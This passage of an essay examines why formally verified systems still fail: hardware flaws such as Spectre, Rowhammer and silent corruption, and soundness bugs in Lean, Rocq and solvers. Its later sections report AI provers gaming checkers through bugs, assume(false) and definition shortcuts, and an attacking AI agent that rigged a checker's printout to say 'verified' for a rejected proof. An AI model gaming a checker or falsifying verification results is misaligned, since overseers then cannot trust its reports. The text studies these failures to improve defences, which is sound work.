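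Kobeissi is not a neutral critic, because his firm, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic software, was in an open quarrel with Cryspen, and later released a competitor to hpke-rs. But most of his findings are easy to check because the code is public. Cryspen fixed the faulty signature check, and VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) records repairs to other bugs.

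The translation from program to model can also go wrong. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into F\*, the language used for the proofs. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) calls verification a "facade" when it covers less than it appears to. An accompanying post (Symbolic Software, 2026) presents insecure Rust programs that pass ordinary tests. Hax translates them, without giving a warning, into models that behave differently from the programs. Kobeissi built these examples deliberately, so they don't show that such errors are common. They matter most when the person who wrote the code may be dishonest.

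Apple's experience with the same standards is more encouraging. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple found a missing step while formally verifying its own ML-DSA code. The omission gave wrong results in rare cases, and Apple fixed it before release. Ordinary tests would probably have missed it.

### Whether these failures count against verification

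One can argue that neither bug in the compression experiment counts against the proof. The theorem was about code written in Lean, and it is still true. Few people would call a bug in Java's runtime a bug in every Java program. Gopinathan himself concludes that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover, so on this view the title of his post is misleading. The opposing view is that people run the whole program. If a malicious ZIP file lets an attacker into someone's computer, knowing that the mistake was in the runtime is little help to them, especially if they were promised that the program was correct.

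Errors in the proved parts are the right evidence about whether proof works, and by that measure proof has done very well. But someone deciding whether to rely on a system has to count every error, because a single one at the boundary of the verified code can be enough to lose data.

A count of bugs in verified code is informative only if the boundary of that code is fixed in advance. If developers can declare a part unverified after someone finds a bug in it, the claim "no bugs in the verified code" can never turn out false. Verdi's memory failure is a borderline case, since the crashing function came from proved code. The false lemma in libcrux is a clearer case because Cryspen's own status page had placed it inside the boundary, although the error was in the proof and did no known harm to the running program.

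Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography. The two projects differed in how they dealt with these failures, both in documenting the limits of each proof and in having the automatic build check the proofs. Kobeissi therefore recommends better practice rather than rejecting formal verification.

The boundary is also a good place to test because it is small. The components where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically had a few hundred lines of code. To test Verdi's connecting layer, the researchers removed the proved code, ran small test programs directly on the layer, and checked whether it delivered messages intact and recovered its records after a crash. Together with the fuzzer and some checks on specifications and tools, these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

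## Hardware that departs from its model

Even a proof that covers the compiler and every line of a program assumes that the processor and memory work as their documentation describes. The developers of seL4 list this among their assumptions. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof could remove this assumption, and that program verification was therefore impossible in principle.

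### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make things happen in a machine. The argument has three premises:

1. A mathematical proof can establish facts only about abstract objects.
2. A running program is part of a physical machine, so its effects depend on how that machine behaves.
3. People learn how a physical machine behaves from experience, which never gives certainty.
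4. Therefore, no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Many computer scientists were furious. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's paper "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man, since he cited nobody who had claimed that a proof gives an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that his target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that one can in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* points out, Hoare also wrote in that paper that even if the program, the compiler and the hardware design had all been proved correct, confidence in the results would still be limited by "the reliability of the electronics".

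Some replies try to show that verification is possible. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, observes that programs are verified against a specification, and that every program, even one running on a real machine, meets a specification that is trivially true. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but such a proof has no practical value. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device. Proofs about programs are then clearly possible, but users depend on the code.

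In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Barwise gave a better answer. He agreed that no proof can guarantee how a physical system will behave, but pointed out that all applied mathematics has the same limit. An astronomer who calculates a satellite's orbit also reasons about a model, and trusts the result because such models have made accurate predictions in the past. Barwise thought that models of computers are more accurate than most, because people build computers and know how they work. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes a similar point about Newton's laws, which are not exactly true but were accurate enough to land people on the moon.

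Fetzer conceded that people can verify physical systems in a "relative" sense, which is never conclusive, and denied having called verification useless. He was right that mathematics alone can't show that a machine matches its model. But the match can still be good, and one has to examine each machine to find out.

### Comparing models with chips

The Viper microprocessor shows how loose the connection between a proof and a physical chip can be. Researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed it in the 1980s for safety-critical uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, and companies sold it as a verified chip. Avra Cohn, who carried out the main proofs, objected to such unqualified claims. She explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the finished proof related a description of Viper's instructions to a slightly more detailed description, and did not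 examine how the chip does arithmetic. A proof for a third description, which did include arithmetic, was incomplete. None of the descriptions covered transistors or electrical effects.

Cohn reports errors in the first two descriptions that were absent from the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. While translating a circuit diagram into logic, she accidentally swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and noticed the mistake only later, by luck, while looking through it unsystematically. Otherwise, she might have proved theorems about a design that didn't match the actual chip.

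Engineers can look for such mismatches systematically. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, recommend writing specifications that a computer can run as a test. Engineers record what a real machine does, and software checks whether the specification allows it. If it doesn't, either the machine or the specification is wrong. These tests cover only the recorded behaviour, but they provide evidence that the machine matches its specification, which verifiers often assume.

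Real processors often do things their manuals leave out. *SoK* (Krishnan Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews tools that fuzz hardware. One of them, Sandsifter, tried 937 million instructions and found almost four million undocumented ones, though many are probably variants of the same few instructions. Undocumented instructions can be harmless, but the failure of a documented protection is more serious. In 2024 researchers in Germany used another of these tools, RISCVuzz, to find such a failure, which they called GhostWrite, in a RISC-V processor made by T-Head. One faulty instruction writes directly to physical memory and bypasses the checks that keep programs apart, so an ordinary program can overwrite the operating-system kernel. A proof that programs can't interfere with each other would still hold for the processor as documented, but not for the actual one.

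### Spectre and Meltdown

In GhostWrite, the chip violates its documentation. Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that several groups published in January 2018, are more troubling because a processor can follow its documentation and still leak secrets.

Software developers rely on the instruction set, a description of how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. It doesn't specify how long an instruction takes, so designers are free to make chips faster. One way is to predict the result of a test and execute the instructions that would follow. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards their results, but it does not undo changes to its cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data.

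Suppose a program contains these lines, and an attacker can choose x:

```
if x < size:
    y = table[list[x] * 512]
```

The list has 16 items. At position 1,000, far past its end, there is a secret byte with the value 83. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker runs the lines many times with values of x below 16, so the processor learns to predict that the test will succeed.
2. The attacker removes `size` from the cache and sets x to 1,000. The processor has to fetch `size` from slow main memory, and meanwhile it runs ahead.
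3. It reads the secret, 83, multiplies it by 512 and loads entry 42,496 of the table into the cache.
4. When `size` arrives, the test fails and the processor discards y.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 table entries that the secret could have selected. Entry 42,496 is much faster than the others, so the secret is 83.

A verifier would correctly prove that this program never reads past the end of its list, because under the instruction set's rules, a read that the processor cancels never happened. But the attacker still learns the secret from the timing, which isn't in the model.

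Meltdown used a similar trick against the operating system. Many Intel processors checked too late whether a program was allowed to read a piece of memory. The program eventually got an error, but by then the processor had used the forbidden byte to choose what to load into the cache. Operating system developers responded by hiding most of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, which slowed some of those programs.

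Cryptographers had known for years that timing can leak secrets, so they wrote "constant-time" programs, in which a secret never affects which branch the program takes, which address it reads, or what inputs it gives to an instruction whose duration varies. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) explain in *Granite* that this discipline depends on a model of what the hardware leaks, and that Spectre and Meltdown broke the model. Simpler assumptions can also fail. The verified library HACL\* assumes that multiplying two integers always takes the same time, but on some processors it doesn't.

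### Rowhammer

Nearly every proof about software assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory chip rewrites every row of cells about 15 times a second. In 2014 Kim and colleagues reported, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, that repeatedly opening one row makes the neighbouring rows lose charge faster. If a bit loses too much charge before the next rewrite, it flips. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In the worst case, this took only 139,000 openings of a row, and a program can open a row about a million times between rewrites.

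A Rowhammer attack flips bits in memory using a program that only has to read its own memory, which every operating system allows. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google showed how an attacker could use it against Native Client, a system that let the Chrome browser run machine code from websites. Before the code ran, a checker confirmed that it obeyed certain rules. One rule was that code must round an address down to a multiple of 32 before jumping there, so that it could land only on instructions the checker had inspected. Seaborn and Dullien waited until the checker had approved the code, then flipped a bit in it so that it rounded one address but jumped to another.

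Three years earlier, in *RockSalt*, Morrisett and colleagues had used Coq to prove that a checker for a 32-bit version of Native Client was correct. The attack was on the 64-bit version, whose checker had no such proof. A proof wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the checker judged the code correctly when it read it, and the code changed afterwards.

Manufacturers have since built defences into memory chips, and researchers have repeatedly got around them. *Phoenix* (2025), by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reports bit flips in all 15 of the recent DDR5 modules tested, which came from one large manufacturer. *GPUHammer*, published the same year by researchers at the University of Toronto, demonstrates the attack on the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. Flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of an image-recognition network from 80% to less than 1%. One flip can do so much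 damage because it can make a stored number far larger. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. Any theorem about a network's behaviour applies to the particular numbers in that network, so it no longer covers the network once a flip has changed one of them.

### Silent data corruption

Some processors calculate wrongly without anyone attacking them. A part may have a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed, or it may wear out. If the processor raises no error signal, the error is called silent data corruption. Such faults are too rare to study on a few computers, so most of the evidence comes from companies that run very large numbers of them.

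*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. (A core is a unit of a processor that runs programs.) *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) reported hundreds of faulty processors across hundreds of thousands of machines at Meta. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) covered tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba, of which 3.61 in every 10,000 were faulty. The companies counted different things, but all three results are roughly consistent with one faulty machine in a thousand. The true rates are probably higher, because each company could count only the faults that its tests detected.

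A rate of 3.61 faulty processors in 10,000 matters little to the owner of one computer, but a data centre with 10,000 such processors would have 3.6 faulty ones on average and only about a 3% chance (e^(−3.61)) of having none. Whether it is reasonable to assume correct hardware therefore depends on how much hardware a system uses.

The faults can be extremely selective. Meta traced some missing files to a core that computed 1.1⁵³, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, although it did many other calculations correctly. A program that used the result to calculate a file's size treated the file as empty and skipped it. Paulson compares computers to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, and the fault in this core was nearly as specific.

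Google found a core that made mistakes in encryption. When the same core decrypted the data, it made the matching mistake and returned the original text, but any other core produced gibberish. A program that checked its encryption by decrypting the result on the same core would not have detected the error. The program could even have had a proof that decryption always restores the original, like lean-zip's theorem about compression.

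Training a large AI model uses thousands of processors for weeks, which makes it especially exposed to hardware faults. In its 2024 report on the model Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors, and attributed six to silent data corruption. Errors that don't interrupt training are harder to notice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma et al., 2025) compared training on healthy and faulty machines. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the faulty machines could still produce a model with different weights from one trained on healthy machines.

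### The Airbus A320 recall

Radiation can also flip bits in healthy hardware. When a fast particle passes through a chip, it can leave enough charge behind to turn a 0 into a 1. Computers in aircraft are more exposed than those on the ground because they have less atmosphere above them.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down, and the crew landed in Florida. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* cites US investigators as saying that 22 people were injured. A month later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, and told airlines to modify affected aircraft before their next flight. Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* puts the number of grounded aircraft at 6,000.

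The Greek news site Reporter wrote at the time that the problem was in a computer that turns the pilot's commands into movements of the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. Mechanics could fix about two thirds of the affected aircraft in around two hours each by restoring an earlier version of the software. Hundreds of others might need new hardware. Thales, which makes the computer, said that the computer fully met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question.

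The physical cause is still in dispute. Nautilus links the incident to the solar storms that produced bright northern lights late that year, and quotes Fan Lei of the University of Surrey, who attributes the grounding to cosmic radiation. RadarOnline's *Airliner Attacked From Outer Space* (2026) quotes another Surrey expert, Clive Dyer, who thinks the sun's radiation was too weak that day and blames a particle from a distant exploding star. RadarOnline is a tabloid, and it says the aircraft fell thousands of feet instead of 100, which is a reason to treat its account with caution. Neither article cites a finding by the investigators that radiation of any kind caused the upset. A flipped bit usually leaves no physical trace, so it is hard to confirm radiation as the cause or rule it out.

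Older software cannot keep radiation out of a chip. If Airbus's explanation is right, reverting to the earlier version helped because it coped better with corrupted data, whichever particle caused the corruption. Software that is correct on perfect hardware may therefore be less safe than software designed to handle errors, and a proof that assumes perfect hardware can't distinguish between them.

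### Error-correcting codes and voting computers

Engineers have long built systems on the assumption that parts will fail. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it locate an error. To store the four bits 1011, for example, it can put them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and use positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. The bit in position 1 makes the number of 1s in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. The bit in position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the bit in position 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. This gives the word 0110011.

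If bit 6 flips, the checks at positions 2 and 4 fail. The memory adds 2 and 4 to locate the error and flips bit 6 back. But if bits 3 and 5 both flip, the same two checks fail, so the memory flips bit 6, which was correct, and the word then has three errors and passes every check.

Server memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flip and detect any two, but three flips can look like one. *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar et al., 2019) showed that Rowhammer can produce errors that this memory does not detect. The codes work very well against random radiation, which seldom flips three bits in one word, but less well against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. They also don't help with faulty calculations. Meta's defective core, for example, would have stored its incorrect 0 with valid check bits.

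Several computers can catch wrong calculations by doing the same work and voting on the result. Viper's designers planned for this by making the chip stop as soon as it detected an error in itself, so that others running alongside it could carry on. As with separately written programs that vote, the errors may not be independent. Suppose each of three computers has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a wrong result in any hour. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least two computers being wrong in the same hour would be about three in 100 million, but if just one error in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, the chance rises to about one in a million. Ariane 5's backup failed along with the main unit because both ran the same software. Voting also multiplies the cost of the hardware, which is easier to justify for a flight computer than for a data centre.

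The voting procedure can also be wrong. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft had three units measuring the angle at which its wings met the air. If one reading differed sharply from the others, the flight computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. One unit malfunctioned and sent two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The second arrived just as the computers resumed using new readings, so they accepted it and pushed the nose down. The Australian investigators considered whether a particle had caused the malfunction but could not confirm it.

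Formal verification can help here, because voting and error handling are themselves programs. Engineers can include faults in the model, for instance by allowing any one of three units to send any value at any time, and prove that the aircraft still responds safely. The proof then assumes that at most one unit fails at a time. This is a much weaker assumption than that the hardware is perfect, and engineers can compare it with failure records.

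### Adding timing to the model

For Spectre and similar attacks, the remedy is to include timing in the model. Lau and colleagues' Granite is a method for proving that a processor leaks nothing through timing beyond what a written contract allows. The contract adds to the instruction set a list of what an observer may learn, such as which addresses a program reads. Let L(p, s) be everything the contract reveals when a program runs with public data p and secret data s, and let T(p, s) be the chip's actual timing, clock cycle by clock cycle. In the simplest case, the processor is secure if for every p:

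if L(p, s₁) = L(p, s₂) for all secrets s₁ and s₂, then T(p, s₁) = T(p, s₂) for all secrets s₁ and s₂

If the contract reveals nothing about the secrets, the timing must not reveal anything about them either. A processor would fail this condition if, after a wrong prediction, it loaded a different table entry for each secret and the cache then affected the timing.

An instruction set deliberately leaves some choices to the designer, which makes leaks hard to rule out. For example, when a device interrupts the processor, the processor may respond at once or finish a few more instructions first. A chip that responded at once only when a secret bit was 1 would satisfy an ordinary specification, since both responses are allowed, but it would reveal the bit. In Granite, the designer must show that only public information determines such choices. The designer can otherwise make them freely, so chips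 can still differ in timing.

Lau and colleagues applied the method to a small processor that uses a subset of the RISC-V instructions and predicts branches. They combined the result with a proof about Salsa20, an encryption program, into a single Rocq theorem about the program running on that processor. The theorem refers directly to the chip's timing, so a mistake in the contract could not make it misleading. Unlike patches for known attacks, it also covers timing attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they rely on differences of at least one clock cycle.

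The verified processor runs one thread at a time, can't modify its own instructions, and is far simpler than the chips in phones and servers. Lau and colleagues don't yet know how to extend the method to chips whose parts run on different clocks. They leave out power consumption, timing differences within a clock cycle, and attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They also haven't connected the theorem to a verified compiler. Because the theorem is about the design, one still has to trust Rocq's kernel, the tools that turn the design into a circuit, and the factory. If a defective transistor or hammering a memory row changes a bit, the chip no longer matches the theorem's model.

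A richer model could include some of these effects, but it would be harder to use. In *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, Paulson (2023) recalls that Gordon, a pioneer of the field, modelled circuits using logic alone, while Glynn Winskel proposed a more elaborate model that included signal strength. Gordon's models have held up well, and Winskel's seems not to have caught on. Paulson argues that a model must be simple enough for people to understand both it and its limits.

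## Errors in the tools that check proofs

Even with the right specification and an accurate model, a proof guarantees nothing if the program that checked it was wrong to accept it. Most bugs in a proof checker only make it crash or reject a valid proof, but a soundness bug lets it accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". In 2026 people found many more, often with the help of AI models.

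### One false theorem is enough

If a checker accepts proofs of both a statement A and its negation, not-A, it will also accept a proof of any other statement B, for example that a certain flight-control program never crashes. Since A is a theorem, so is "A or B", which requires only one of the two to be true. But not-A is also a theorem, so B follows. The same steps would prove that the program always crashes. Logicians call this principle *ex falso quodlibet*, "from a falsehood, anything". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, therefore count a proof as assurance only if the system behind it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

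People who find a soundness bug usually demonstrate it by proving False, a statement that should have no proof. Anyone can then use that proof to prove any other statement.

A user can also prove False without any bug, by assuming statements that contradict each other. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a file that declares a statement as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Such a proof is easy to spot because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, but a bug in the kernel may leave no trace in that list.

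Every proof has to pass the kernel, so a mistake elsewhere in a proof assistant should do no harm. A small kernel leaves fewer places for dangerous mistakes. HOL Light keeps its kernel short partly by using proofs to construct data types such as lists and trees outside it. Lean's kernel has thousands of lines and works out the rules for such types itself, so it contains some intricate code where mistakes are most harmful.

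### Rocq and Lean in 2026

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post from July 2026, mentions earlier soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In March a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in Rocq, and it found several.

A file for the proof assistant Lean can contain programs that run while Lean checks the file. Mathematicians use these programs to define notation and automate tedious steps, but programs in a hostile file can interfere with the checker, for instance by changing what the word `theorem` does. Lean's developers therefore recommend checking proofs from untrusted sources with a tool called comparator. It runs the file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data and has the kernel check the data separately. It also confirms that the theorem is the one the user asked for and that the proof uses only permitted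 axioms.

The first fix came out on 22 July. The release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) credit Patrick Hulin, who used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the bug. It did not affect Comparator. A hostile program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only from inside the kernel's own process, where cruder attacks were already possible.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. Forum user skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When one data type contains another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. This step could drop some of the original type's parameters, and the kernel never checked the dropped ones, so they could contain a badly formed expression. Lean's front end would have rejected the definition,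 but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel. The developers describe this as an error in the kernel's implementation and not in Lean's logic. They acknowledge in Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 that Comparator did not stop the "disproof".

The false disproof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameters that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug in that it didn't check a type's name in another kind of expression. The spot that Lean's kernel never inspected contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted because of this bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the latest version had fixed it, but the version that accepted the file was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim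 Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggests that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested the compression library lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August, and its release notes list twelve related changes. Five of them fix soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of those five problems could let a false proof pass comparator.

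*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security firm Trail of Bits, poked fun at Anthropic's genuine and very long formalization of the theorem. The firm had been trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6 when it found a fault in a Lean library function that extracts part of a text. When the part's position is extremely distant, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean normally evaluates such expressions by the logical definition, but its `native_decide` command proves a statement by compiling and running it. Using both methods, the firm proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

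The kernel worked correctly in this case. Using `native_decide` makes the kernel accept the compiled result on trust, and Lean records this as an extra axiom, which appeared in the false proof's list of axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the command extends the trusted computing base from the kernel to the entire compiler, and recommends that anyone who scores AI-written proofs forbid or restrict it.

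Version 4.34.0, on 14 September, closed three more routes to False. Lean's notes credit Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who found them using the company's internal models:

- The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal. The test can miss a true equality, so it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored earlier answers and chained them together, so the result of one test could depend on which tests had come before.
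- Another test returned "no" in some cases where it should have rejected the whole expression, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the false proof too.
- Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an input could push the count past its maximum. It wrapped around, as in Math.abs, and the runtime could then release memory that was still in use.

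All three errors require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter almost only to people who check proofs from strangers.

### Solvers and certificates

Solver-based verifiers usually have no small kernel to check their proofs. Verus accepts a program if z3, a large and widely used solver, returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula that Verus sends it. When a solver finds a formula satisfiable, it can supply values that make the formula true, and anyone can check them. An "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to check unless the solver also writes a certificate, which is a proof in small steps that a separate program can check.

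Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two variables, x and y, each true or false, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four conditions, and the certificate needs two steps to show this. The first, numbered 5, is that x must be true, and it refers to conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, which violates condition 2. The second step is a contradiction, and it refers to step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, which violates condition 4. The checker only has to follow these references, not search for a proof, so it can be small enough to verify.

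Philipp had AI agents extend z3 to write certificates for its answers, and had them build verified checkers for those certificates. The checkers confirmed z3's answer to all 3,726 formulas that Verus produced for 20 packages of Rust code. Philipp wrote all 20 packages, and three of them were the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's programs. Certifying the answers took only about as long as the original verification.

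Tests of existing tools, partly against the new checkers, found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero in base 8, so it treats variable 010 as variable 8. It can therefore report a contradiction between "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false". Another checker accepted a final contradiction without any supporting reasons. Z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" to a formula about finite sets, though Verus never sends it formulas of that kind. Within three days of Philipp's reports, the developers of the solver clasp had fixed both of its reported defects, and Z3's developers had closed all three reports about Z3, two of them with a fix.

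Sundance, a new solver that writes its own proofs, ignored commands that withdraw an earlier assumption, so it refuted a different problem from the one the user had posed. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the problem Sundance had solved. A checker can catch this kind of error only if it reads the user's original problem itself.

Errors can also occur earlier, when Verus translates a program into the formula that z3 checks. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus used for the study that let it verify a false claim. In each case, Verus produces the wrong formula, z3 correctly finds that formula unsatisfiable, and the certificate is valid. Philipp's tools check the last stage of the translation, but the earlier stages remain in the trusted computing base.

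### Proofs written to pass the checker

The soundness bugs found in 2026 are a small risk for proofs that honest people write. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true gains nothing from such a bug and is very unlikely to hit one by accident. After a bug is fixed, anyone can recheck an old library with the repaired kernel, and a proof that relied on the bug will fail.

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train AI models to write proofs, rewarding the model whenever the checker accepts its proof. If the checker accepts a false proof, the model gets the same reward as for a valid one, so training strengthens whatever behavior produced the false proof.

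DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese model from 2025, has already exploited such an error. The proof assistant Lean has a command, `apply?`, that searches the library for useful theorems during work on a proof. A finished proof must not contain this command, but before version 4.20.0 a bug could make Lean report success even though the theorem had not passed the kernel's usual check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three published DeepSeek proofs that depended on the bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's own paper described the exploit. The smaller of two versions of the model had beaten the larger one on some problems, and *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller version may have learned to exploit the bug while the larger one had not.

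The model got around the kernel without exploiting a flaw in it, and easier ways to do this are common. Philipp mentions an earlier system whose model learned to write `assume(false)`, which tells the verifier to assume a contradiction. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. If developers close these loopholes and keep rewarding accepted proofs, bugs in the kernel itself become the remaining loopholes that earn the most reward.

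In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone would post a flawed AI-written Lean proof and it would take 48 hours or more for anyone to discover the flaw. To count, the proof must be of an apparently significant result and pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

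Both bettors expect more soundness bugs and expect AI models to exploit them. The one betting on yes also works in computer security, where attacks such as Rowhammer have overturned assumptions that seemed safe. He argues that Lean is an obvious place for AI companies to train models, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found their Lean bugs in a deliberate search or while cheating in training.

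His opponent, who writes and reviews extensions to Lean, doubts that experts could examine a cheat for two days without finding it. To interfere with Lean, a file has to use unusual commands that are easy to search for. Experts can also examine the exported proof in many ways, since it is inert data, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to fail elsewhere. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean text, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. He worries most about volume, because a model could bury a small trick in a hundred million lines.

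The bet concerns claimed solutions to famous problems, where errors are more likely to be found because experts are suspicious from the start. A false proof that some image decoder never misuses memory would get little such scrutiny and could go unnoticed for years without affecting the bet. If the answer turns out to be yes, the cause may be a badly stated theorem, which would be no evidence against the checker.

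### Independent and verified checkers

The simplest remedy is to check every proof with two kernels by different programmers, so that a false proof passes only if both accept it. Of the three routes to False that OpenAI reported in September, nanoda caught the first, accepted the second, and was not exposed to the third because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. The Collatz file shows that one proof can combine two unrelated bugs, so an attacker could defeat both kernels by finding a bug in each and a way to trigger both. That is harder than defeating one kernel, but plainly possible. The two kernels must also be designed independently. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, had the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the original kernel's design.

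Another remedy is to prove the checker correct. Mario Carneiro and others are working on a proof that his checker, lean4lean, follows the rules of Lean's logic. The proof is incomplete, and the missing parts include the treatment of nested data types, where the Collatz bug was. Candle, a version of HOL Light, is much further along. Its developers have proved that it accepts only valid theorems, and the proof extends to the machine code. (Kumar is one of them, and his company uses Candle, so he has an interest in showing that other checkers fail.) But Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic and can't read Lean's libraries.

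Checkers verified down to machine code can be slower. Philipp's checker for one type of certificate ran about eight times faster than an existing checker whose proof covers its machine code, but users of Philipp's checker have to trust the Rust compiler.

Philipp also tested the new system by deliberately introducing faults. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software around them failed in six places. In one case, an attacking AI agent changed the function that prints the result, so that on a hidden signal the program printed "verified" for a proof it had just rejected. The theorem about the checker was still true, because it did not cover printing. Philipp has since fixed these faults, but he warns that AI models from a single family wrote and reviewed almost everything and may miss the same errors.

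### What a checker cannot prove about itself

A proof assistant can't settle the matter by proving its own soundness. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. For example, if Lean's logic is consistent, a program that searches for a proof of False in Lean will run forever, but Lean can't prove that it will. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

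Gödel's theorem limits what Lean can prove about its own logic, but Lean can still prove that a particular kernel follows the rules of that logic. The Collatz bug was a failure to follow those rules, so a proof like the one planned for lean4lean could have exposed it. Confidence in the rules themselves has to come from elsewhere. In 2019 Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory with added axioms for certain very large sets is consistent. Candle's soundness proof also assumes a form of set theory. Mathematicians have worked with such theories for decades without finding a contradiction, which is strong evidence that the theories are consistent but does not prove it.

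Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a more practical problem in 1984. An attacker could alter a compiler to add a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and to copy both changes into any compiler it compiles. After compiling this version once, the attacker could restore the original source. Anyone who then recompiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler, and reading the source would not reveal the changes. Such a compiler could make a proof checker accept a particular false statement chosen by the attacker, even if the checker's source had been proved correct.

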